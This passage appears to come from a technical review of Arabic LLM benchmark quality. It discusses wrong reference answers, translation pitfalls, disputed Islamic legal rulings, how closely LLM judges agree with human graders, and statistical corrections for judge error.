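The Jais audit removed 3,634 of 69,168 items (5.3%). For about half of these, at least two of the three models labelled the reference answer incorrect. Most of the audited items are multiple choice, so the overall rate may not apply to open questions. In the two sets of open questions, the audit removed 13 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (1.0%) and 11 of 200 legal questions (5.5%).

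Audits of MedAraBench show how much the result depends on the auditor. The Jais team found 896 faults in 4,927 items. QIMMA kept the same number of items after its screening, so the Jais team may have started with a set that had already been screened once. In QIMMA's results, a Qwen3-235B model scored only 23.7% on this benchmark. Likelihood scoring may understate what the model knew, but the model may also have known too little medicine to recognise a wrong answer.

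The three newer models could have removed good questions, though. The published scores allow a rough check. Gemma-4-31B-it scored 75.3% on MedAraBench before the removals and 88.8% after them, so it matched the reference on only about 15% of the removed items. Falcon-H1-1.5B, a much weaker model, matched about 21%. The weaker model would be unlikely to do better on sound questions, so this supports the audit. However, the team looked for faults only among questions that strong models had got wrong, and that selection alone would lower a strong model's match rate on the removed items.

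The same selection misses any wrong reference that matches the answers of all the strong models. Two of the auditors, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, were also among the models tested, so they helped decide which of their own apparent mistakes would count. Gemini gained 14.3 points on MedAraBench, the most of any model, compared with an average gain of 9.3. Rankings hardly changed, so the faults matter more for measuring how often a model is right than for identifying the best model.

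### What translation does to a reference answer

Translating a question into Arabic can make its reference answer wrong. In the Arabic version of GSM8K, one question asks how many letters a child writes when she copies out the alphabet several times. The reference answer is 130, five times the 26 letters of the English alphabet. The Arabic alphabet has 28 letters, so a reader of the Arabic question would reasonably answer 140.

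Sometimes the translator needs a fact that isn't in the English answer. Suppose a question asks how two scientists were related and the reference answer is "uncle". Arabic has one word for a father's brother, عم (ʿamm), and another for a mother's brother, خال (khāl). If the translator picks the wrong one, a grader will mark correct answers wrong.

For SimpleQA-Verified-Ar, the Jais team used gemma-4-31B-it, an open Google model, to translate all 1,000 questions and reference answers in SimpleQA Verified, and people verified the translations. This check can catch mistakes such as the wrong Arabic word for "uncle", but it doesn't add other correct answers. For example, "Alfred Nobel" has several Arabic spellings, but the translated reference contains only one, and even a careful reviewer has no reason to change it. A judge should accept the others, which means recognising variant spellings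 far more often than when judging English answers.

Storing the English answer next to the Arabic one would let the judge check an unfamiliar Arabic spelling against the original name. The Jais team did something similar for AA-LCR-Ar, a translated set of 100 questions about long documents. They kept names in the reference answers in Latin letters and prompted the judge to match names across scripts.

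An LLM judge gave each response one of the three SimpleQA labels. For the English questions, the judge was gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. In these results, the F-score is the harmonic mean that Wei and colleagues use for SimpleQA, and the abstention rate is the share of questions without a correct answer on which the model declined to answer:

| Model | F-score, English | F-score, Arabic | Abstention, English | Abstention, Arabic |
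|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75.2 | 72.9 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.3 | 72.3 | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 55.2 | 53.0 | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33.5 | 29.4 | 63.4% | 40.8% |
| gemma-4-31B-it | 11.2 | 10.7 | 11.0% | 10.5% |
| Jais 3, 375B | 5.5 | 8.5 | 93.5% | 76.7% |

The difference between the two F-scores doesn't by itself show a difference in knowledge. Gemini never abstained, so its drop of 2.3 points means 23 fewer correct answers out of 1,000. Bad translations or names that the judge failed to match could account for all 23. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored the same in both languages, so translation faults can't have lowered its score much unless something else raised it, such as a more lenient judge in Arabic.

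Gemma-4-31B-it wrote the Arabic references, so its spellings of names are more likely to match them than another model's. Its score is low in both languages and drops only slightly from English to Arabic, but we can't tell from the table whether matching spellings helped. Jais 3 has a higher F-score in Arabic than in English, probably because it attempted more of the Arabic questions.

### When more than one answer is right

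Bhatia and colleagues avoid most of this problem by limiting their benchmark, IslamicFaithQA, to questions with a single answer. They leave disputes between schools of law to later work, which could use several reference answers or groups of equivalent answers.

Their rule makes grading much simpler, but the benchmark can't show whether a model handles a legal dispute properly. The rule also works only if somebody notices the dispute. GPT-4.1 rewrote the questions from existing datasets, and if it didn't know that jurists disagree, it could have written a question with one answer where there should be two. The human check of the questions covered only their difficulty and topic. GPT-4.1 also graded the responses, so the same gap in its knowledge could affect the grade.

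Some reference answers in IslamicFaithQA may be incomplete because one of its source datasets, QIAS, contains faulty questions. The Jais audit removed 102 of 1,000 inheritance questions from QIAS, mostly because several options were correct or overlapped. Rewriting such a question without its options hides the fault, but the reference would still omit any second correct answer. Inheritance law makes up 26.4% of IslamicFaithQA, although the rewritten questions may not include the ones the audit removed.

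Sibaee, Nacar and colleagues (2025), in *From Guidelines to Practice*, object to a ruling in AlGhafa, an older Arabic benchmark, because scholars disagree about it. The ruling is that fasting on the "day of doubt", when people aren't sure whether Ramadan has begun, is a sunna (a recommended practice). They quote it without the rest of its question, so it could have been a deliberately wrong option. One member of the team also reviewed 100 AlGhafa items and scored 26 of them below five out of ten for correctness, which is a high share but only one person's judgement.

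A developer who wants to keep disputed questions can store a list of accepted answers or write a rubric, a set of criteria that a response must meet. In an invented example, the question is ما حكم صلاة الوتر؟ (mā ḥukm ṣalāt al-witr?, "What is the ruling on the witr prayer?"), about a prayer that Muslims perform at night. The Hanafi school considers it واجب (wājib, "obligatory"), while the other three Sunni schools consider it سنة مؤكدة (sunna muʾakkada, "strongly recommended"). The single reference answer is "strongly recommended", while the list of accepted answers contains both rulings. The rubric also accepts either ruling, but if the response names a school, the ruling must be the one that school holds.

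| Response | Single reference | List | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly recommended | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Obligatory | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Obligatory for Hanafis, strongly recommended for the others | Reject | Unclear | Accept |
| Obligatory for Shafiʿis | Reject | Accept | Reject |

Under the single reference, the third response is marked wrong because part of it contradicts the reference, even though it is the most informative of the four. Under the list, the last response is marked correct, even though it gives the wrong ruling for the Shafiʿi school. Only the rubric leads to the right score for all four, but someone has to write it and a judge has to apply it.

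For most short factual questions, a list of accepted answers is enough, and the scorer can keep the highest score against any of them, as the MLQA script does. The Jais team uses this rule when training models in grammatical analysis, where a sentence can have more than one valid parse. But its test of adding vowel marks to whole passages has one reference per passage and counts a valid alternative as an error.

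Accepting any one answer from the reference list is wrong for questions that need several answers together. Tunisia borders Algeria and Libya, so "Algeria" alone is an incomplete answer to "Which countries does Tunisia border?", but it would get full marks. The stored data therefore has to distinguish "any of these" from "all of these". It may also need a date, since some correct answers change over time. NATO, for example, once had 15 members.

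The rubrics in the Jais team's test of Arabic office work go further and treat the reference as only one valid solution. Each criterion must follow from the task or its input files. Numerical criteria state a value, a unit and a tolerance, and criteria about judgement accept any conclusion that the evidence supports. That much detail suits a spreadsheet or a report but would be excessive for a short answer such as the name of a city.

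### When the judge disagrees with the reference

An LLM judge may have learned that NATO has 32 members and then receive a reference answer of 15. It can grade by the reference or by what it learned.

The main reason to follow the reference is that the judge's own answer is often less likely to be correct. Gemma-4-31B-it had an F-score of only 10.7 on SimpleQA-Verified-Ar, so a judge of similar ability would have little basis for overruling those references. If it did overrule them, it would tend to favour models that make the same mistakes. And if one judge overrules the reference and another doesn't, their scores are no longer comparable.

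But wrong references are common enough that ignoring the judge's objections would waste useful information. The Arabic audits removed some items, and Ho and colleagues discarded 39 of their 200 English questions because the references were wrong.

A calculation with invented error rates shows why the judge should flag an item without changing the grade. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 references are wrong. The judge objects to 80% of the wrong ones and, by mistake, to 10% of the right ones:

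| | References | Judge objects |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 50 | 40 |
| Right | 950 | 95 |
| Total | 1,000 | 135 |

If the judge could overrule the reference, it would correct 40 items and introduce errors into 95 others. If it only flags those items, an Arabic reader has to check 135 instead of 1,000 and can find 40 of the 50 errors.

Requiring three judges to agree, as the Jais team did, greatly reduces false alarms. If each judge had these error rates and their errors were independent, all three would object to about 26 of the 50 wrong references and only one of the 950 right ones. In practice, models share some mistakes, so they would wrongly reject more of the right references. Unanimity suits automatic removal better than a search for every error, because it misses about half of the wrong references in this example.

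A reviewer checking a flagged item needs evidence beyond the judge's opinion. Alansari and Luqman store a verified source and an explanation with each question in *HalluScore*, so a reviewer can see where the reference came from. If the reference is wrong, the developer should correct or remove it for every model and recalculate all the scores. Changing the grade only where a judge objected would credit some models for the old answer and others for the new one.

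Correcting an item is usually better than removing it, because removal can take out the hardest or most disputed questions. The alphabet question needs only a new reference answer, 140. The Jais team published the items it removed, with the three models' reasons and suggested fixes, but left out the questions and options for five benchmarks because of access or licensing limits. Other developers can use these records to repair and restore some of the questions.

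## How far judges agree with Arabic readers

At least eight Arabic studies have compared an LLM judge's grades with those of Arabic readers. *BALSAM* found a correlation of 0.918, and *Palm* found 0.76. The table below covers the other six, including two not discussed earlier. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) asked six models for Islamic rulings according to each of the four Sunni schools of law. *SAHM* (Elbadry, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on Arabic finance, including the rules of Islamic finance.

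| Study | Judge | Answers checked | Human graders | Agreement between people | Agreement of judge with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatia and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 200 short Islamic answers, half in Arabic | Number not given | κ = 0.51 | 79% same label |
| Atif and colleagues, Arabic | GPT-4o / Claude 3.5 Haiku | 48 rulings | 2 | α = 0.69 | α = 0.68 / 0.46 |
| Atif and colleagues, English | GPT-4o / Claude 3.5 Haiku | 48 rulings | 2 | α = 0.82 | α = 0.77 / 0.73 |
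| Elbadry and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 200 long answers on fatwas, standards and market reports | 2 | κ = 0.84 | r = 0.92 |
| Alshaikh and colleagues | Qwen / GPT-4o | 3,075 answers about tables | 9, in three rounds | – | Model averages within 8 / 16 points |
| *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* | GPT-5.4, the best of five | 302 answers on Egyptian and Iraqi culture and dialect | 1 per answer | – | Average gap of 10.21 points |
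| Doha Historical Dictionary study | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Answers about words in the Quran and Hadith | 1 | – | κ = 0.87 |

Each study measured its judge's agreement with people differently, so the last column can't be used to rank the judges. For example, the table can't show whether GPT-4.1 is a better or worse judge than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### How well the people agreed

Bhatia and colleagues call the kappa of 0.51 in the first row inter-annotator agreement, which normally means agreement between the human graders. It is therefore probably not the chance-corrected version of the 79%. They give no kappa for the judge.

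The judge's kappa depends on how common each label was among the 200 answers. If people and the judge both used the labels in the proportions published for Fanar-2-27B's Arabic answers (48.2% correct, 21.5% incorrect, 30.3% not attempted), chance agreement would be 37%, and 79% agreement would give a kappa of 0.67. With the proportions for Llama-3.1-8B (13.0%, 74.0%, 13.0%), chance agreement would be 58% and kappa would be 0.50. This is almost the same as the reported 0.51, so 0.51 could still be the judge's kappa.

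If it does describe the people, they often disagreed with one another, and the 79% depends on whose labels counted as right. Bhatia and colleagues don't explain how they combined the labels.

Atif and colleagues give the clearest comparison because they measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha for both people and judges. In Arabic, GPT-4o agreed with the two annotators about as well as they agreed with each other (0.68 against 0.69). In English, its agreement with them was slightly lower than theirs with each other (0.77 against 0.82). GPT-4o's alpha was 0.09 lower in Arabic than in English, but the human alpha was 0.13 lower, so GPT-4o's drop may come from less consistent human labels rather than weaker judging. Claude 3.5 Haiku's alpha was 0.27 lower in Arabic, about twice the human drop, which suggests a problem with its Arabic grading.

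However, different people graded the two languages. The two Arabic graders may have had different standards from each other, in which case their lower alpha may have little to do with Arabic. By the convention that Atif and colleagues cite, an alpha of at least 0.8 is reliable, and one between 0.667 and 0.8 supports only tentative conclusions. The alpha for the Arabic human labels barely reaches 0.667.

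Elbadry and colleagues had much more consistent graders, with a kappa of 0.84 after rounding scores on a 0–10 scale to whole numbers. An ordinary kappa treats 7 against 8 as a complete disagreement, so 0.84 would be unusually high on a scale with eleven values. It would be easier to reach with a weighted kappa, which penalises small differences less, but the researchers don't say which version they used.

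The other three studies give no figure for agreement between human graders. In the dictionary study, one person graded the answers. Alshaikh and colleagues used three groups of graders, but each later group reviewed the previous group's grades. This should catch slips, but it doesn't produce independent grades to compare. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, a single native speaker graded each answer, and the research team later found that its Egyptian graders were more lenient than its Iraqi ones. Some of the 10.21-point gap between GPT-5.4 and the human scores may therefore come from inconsistency among the human graders, though the amount is unknown.

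### What the numbers measure

The 10.21 points are less than a tenth of the scale, because scores can fall below zero. Each answer earns points for required content and loses points for errors, and the score is the total as a percentage of the points available. One question asks what Iraqis call the 25,000 and 10,000 dinar notes, which they name after their colours, red and green. Meta's Muse Spark got neither name right. It earned none of the 37 available points and lost 26 for errors, for a score of −70.3%.

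If a judge had missed one of the five-point errors in that answer, the judge's score would have differed from the person's by 13.5 percentage points. So an average gap of 10.21 points can come from disagreement on less than one criterion per answer.

But the judges also had help that an ordinary grading prompt doesn't provide. The human grader wrote the error criteria after reading the response and listed only errors it contained, and the judge received that list without the verdicts. A judge could confirm every listed error and nearly always be right on those criteria. The judges would probably miss more errors if they had to find them without the list.

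Elbadry and colleagues measured their correlation of 0.92 on a different kind of scale, a ten-point rubric. It gives up to four points for the core ruling, two for its conditions and exceptions, two for accuracy, one for clear Arabic and one for a direct answer. The last two points reward qualities other than correctness, so a judge could agree closely with people partly because both reward good Arabic.

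A high correlation doesn't rule out a constant bias, but Elbadry and colleagues also report a mean squared error of 0.41, so the judge's average bias can't exceed the square root of that, 0.64 points out of ten. An error this small is good for scores, but it doesn't directly show how often the judge would accept a wrong answer if it had to label answers "correct" or "incorrect".

The two figures also provide information about the sample. Together they imply that the standard deviation of the human scores was at most about 1.6 points:

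√(0.41 / (1 − 0.92²)) ≈ 1.6

The same limit applies to the judge's scores. But across the 20 models, the judge's average scores on the market-report task alone have a standard deviation of about 2.0, and single answers should vary more than averages. So the 200 answers were probably more alike than the full set, perhaps because a few similar models supplied most of them. This counts in the judge's favour, because a high correlation is harder to get among similar answers.

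Agreement also depends on the subject matter. A question about the source of a Quranic quotation has a definite answer in a dictionary, while grading an answer about Iraqi slang may require judging whether a phrase sounds natural. The dictionary study's kappa of 0.87 is the highest judge–human kappa in the table, but it may reflect easier grading as much as a better judge.

### Comparisons within one study

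Comparing judges on the same task and scale avoids most of these problems. This table shows the five judges from the Egyptian and Iraqi study. The signed error is the judge's score minus the person's, averaged over all answers, so a positive value means that the judge was too lenient. The other columns ignore the sign:

| Judge | Average gap | Signed error | Gap, cultural questions | Gap, linguistic questions |
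|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10.21 | −1.12 | 12.20 | 8.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.61 | +3.32 | 12.04 | 9.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11.35 | +6.10 | 12.64 | 10.04 |
| Qwen Plus | 12.42 | +6.56 | 13.33 | 11.50 |
| Grok 4.3 | 13.03 | +2.01 | 15.37 | 10.59 |

Four of the five judges were lenient. Grok 4.3 had the smallest bias of those four but the largest average gap, so its large errors partly cancelled each other out.

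Every judge did worse on cultural questions, by 1.83 to 4.78 points. This is better evidence about the effect of subject matter than any comparison between studies, since the judges, scale and graders were the same. The ranking of the judges is less certain. GPT-5.4 and Claude graded all 302 answers, but Gemini and Grok graded about 200 each because they didn't grade answers from their own companies' models. The difference between 10.21 and 10.61 could come from the different mix of answers each judge graded.

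Elbadry and colleagues also had a second judge, GPT-4o, score the answers of 14 models on three tasks. GPT-4o gave a higher average than Gemini 2.5 Flash for 34 of the 42 model-task pairs. On fatwa questions, Gemma-3-27B averaged 5.18 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge and 7.35 with GPT-4o. They compared only Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores with people's and found them close, so GPT-4o was probably too lenient.

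The reported conclusion that the second judge preserved the rankings is true of the best and worst models, but on fatwa questions Llama-3.1-70B fell from seventh place to twelfth. A high correlation for one judge therefore doesn't carry over to another, even with the same rubric and the same answers.

Alshaikh and colleagues happened to run a neat test of how answer length affects a judge. Jais 70B often wrote long, repetitive answers, so two people extracted the short answer from each one. The graders and judges then assessed both versions as if they came from different models. The human graders gave the two versions the same accuracy, as they should:

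| Source of tables | People, both versions | GPT-4o: short / long | Qwen: short / long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 49% | 46% / 34% | 51% / 52% |
| Real-world data | 31% | 26% / 15% | 38% / 36% |
| Generated by a model | 45% | 47% / 41% | 53% / 52% |

GPT-4o scored Jais 6 to 12 points lower for the extra words. Qwen hardly reacted to length but scored both versions too high. Verbosity, which badly distorted ROUGE scores in *BALSAM*, can therefore also mislead some LLM judges.

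### Model averages and single answers

The results from Alshaikh and colleagues are all system-level, so errors on single answers may have cancelled out. On Wikipedia tables, for example, Mistral Large scored 71% with Qwen as the judge and 72% with human judges.

To improve the judges, Alshaikh and colleagues added a second round. A program found the answers on which Qwen and GPT-4o disagreed and showed each judge the other's verdict without the reasons. Each judge then had to identify the rubric rules that supported either verdict, and keep or change its own. Afterwards, Qwen's averages matched the human ones to the nearest percentage point for all five sets of answers on both Wikipedia and real-world tables. On the generated tables, it still overrated Jais by 3 and 4 points.

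Qwen probably agreed with people on most single answers too, since errors are unlikely to cancel exactly in ten separate averages, but Alshaikh and colleagues don't report that agreement. The second round only revisits disagreements, so it can't correct a score that both judges got wrong in the first. The exact match in averages needs to be replicated on other data before a developer relies on the method.

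In *CUS-QA*, the non-Arabic benchmark of local knowledge, the best judge's correlation with people was usually above 0.95 for whole models but only about 0.6 to 0.8 for single answers. If grades were simply right or wrong, and both people and the judge accepted half the answers, a correlation of 0.6 would mean they disagreed on 20% of answers, and 0.8 would mean they disagreed on 10%. A judge can therefore rank models almost perfectly while misgrading that many answers.

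The kind of agreement that matters depends on how the scores are used. A leaderboard needs only accurate averages, provided the judge makes similar errors for every model. A system-level correlation is nearly irrelevant for training a model or reading through its mistakes, because both rely on the grade of each answer.

### How precise the figures are

Bhatia and colleagues found 79% agreement on 200 answers in Arabic and English, but they don't report the languages separately. The 95% margin of error is about ±6 points for all 200 answers and ±8 points for 100. If agreement was 79% in each language, the 95% interval for Arabic would run from 71% to 87%. Agreement could also have been 74% in Arabic and 84% in English. That gap would not be statistically significant, because the difference between two groups of 100 has a margin of about ±11 points.

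The alphas from Atif and colleagues rest on 48 answers per language and are even less certain. A rough calculation, which assumes yes-or-no labels and equal numbers of each, gives these intervals:

| Judge and language | Alpha | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Arabic | 0.68 | 0.47 to 0.89 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, Arabic | 0.46 | 0.21 to 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, English | 0.73 | 0.54 to 0.92 |

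Even Claude's apparent weakness in Arabic could be chance, since the gap of 0.27 between its two alphas has a margin of about ±0.32. The comparison between the two judges in Arabic is somewhat more reliable than the overlapping intervals suggest, because both graded the same answers. It gave Atif and colleagues good enough reason to choose GPT-4o, but it doesn't show that Claude models in general grade Arabic badly.

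The interval for the 0.92 from Elbadry and colleagues is about 0.90 to 0.94 if the 200 answers are independent. The 302 answers on Egyptian and Iraqi culture aren't independent, because they respond to only 103 questions. A judge that misapplies the rubric for one question could misgrade all three models' answers to it, so the effective sample is smaller than 302.

### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

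Percentage agreement doesn't show which way a judge errs. Suppose people accept 40% of a model's answers and the judge agrees with them on 79% of the answers. The judge's acceptance rate will be 61% if all the disagreements are false acceptances, and 19% if they are all false rejections.

A developer who knows both error rates can correct the average. The true acceptance rate is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and the false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The score that the judge reports combines the two:

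observed rate = true rate × true acceptance + (1 − true rate) × false acceptance

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate − false acceptance) / (true acceptance − false acceptance)

In the invented table of 100 answers from the first section, the judge accepted 35 of the 40 correct answers (0.875) and 10 of the 60 wrong ones (0.167), and reported 45%. The correction recovers the human figure:

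(0.45 − 0.167) / (0.875 − 0.167) = 0.40

Without the correction, a comparison between languages can go wrong. Let the invented judge grade Arabic, and suppose that the same judge is better in English, with a true acceptance rate of 0.95 and a false acceptance rate of 0.05. A model that is equally accurate in both languages would get these scores:

| True accuracy in both languages | Reported in Arabic | Reported in English |
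|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% | 14% |
| 40% | 45% | 41% |
| 80% | 73% | 77% |

A model whose true accuracy is 40% in both languages scores four points higher in Arabic. The less accurate judge inflates the scores of weak models because they produce more wrong answers that it can accept by mistake. With strong models, false rejections outnumber false acceptances, and the Arabic score is lower instead. Developers therefore can't correct the comparison by subtracting the same number of points from every Arabic score.

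The Arabic judge also reduces the apparent differences between models. A ten-point difference in true accuracy becomes 7.1 points in its scores, compared with 9 points in English. Close scores on an Arabic leaderboard may therefore be partly due to the judge.

The accuracy of the correction depends on how accurately the error rates are estimated. Suppose the judge scores 1,000 new answers at 45%, and the developer takes the error rates from the 100 answers in the invented table. The corrected score is 40%, but its 95% interval runs from about 29% to 51%. If the table had contained 1,000 human-graded answers in the same proportions, the interval would be about 35% to 45%.

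A judge's error rates on one model's answers may not hold for another's. GPT-4o rejected far more of Jais's answers when they were long, so correcting their scores with rates measured on short answers would leave the long ones underrated. The rates also need to come from the same language, prompt and kind of question as the scores they correct. On a benchmark with three labels, developers have to adjust the shares of "correct" and "incorrect" answers separately, because a judge may confuse wrong answers with refusals without affecting the share marked correct.

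None of the Arabic results in the first table includes separate false acceptance and false rejection rates, so readers can't apply the correction to published scores. The signed errors in the Egyptian and Iraqi study come closest, but they are measured in rubric points, and a positive error could come from crediting missing content or from overlooking a mistake.

### Names, dates and spelling

None of the agreement figures in the table are broken down by names, dates or spelling. Bhatia and colleagues balanced their sample by language and difficulty. Alshaikh and colleagues compare judges with people by model and by source of tables, and *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* compares them by subject. The judge in Elbadry and colleagues returns separate warnings for serious errors such as altered figures and invented citations, but people checked only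 the total score.

The prompt that Atif and colleagues used would make some spelling problems harder because it gives the judge the reference answer and the response but not the question. This matters little when both are full sentences about a religious ruling, but the judge would have no way to tell whether a one-word answer such as عمان meant Amman or Oman.

Alshaikh and colleagues publish one example of a numerical answer the judges disagreed on. The reference answer was 4.51%, the model's answer was 4.50%, and the rubric allowed a difference of 0.005. GPT-4o rejected the answer because the difference was 0.01. Qwen accepted it at first, then agreed with GPT-4o in the second round. But the rubric also treats 25% and 0.25 as equal, so their verdict depends on how the numbers are written. As decimals, the two answers are 0.0451 and 0.0450, which are well within the tolerance.

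The rubric's example has a similar problem, since it accepts 1.883 for 1.889, a difference of 0.006. Human graders received the same rules, so they may have had to guess too.

Random samples of this size contain too few such cases to measure a judge's error rate on them. If one answer in 20 depended on telling two similar names apart, a sample of 200 would include about ten. A judge that graded all ten correctly could still have an error rate of up to about 26% on such answers.
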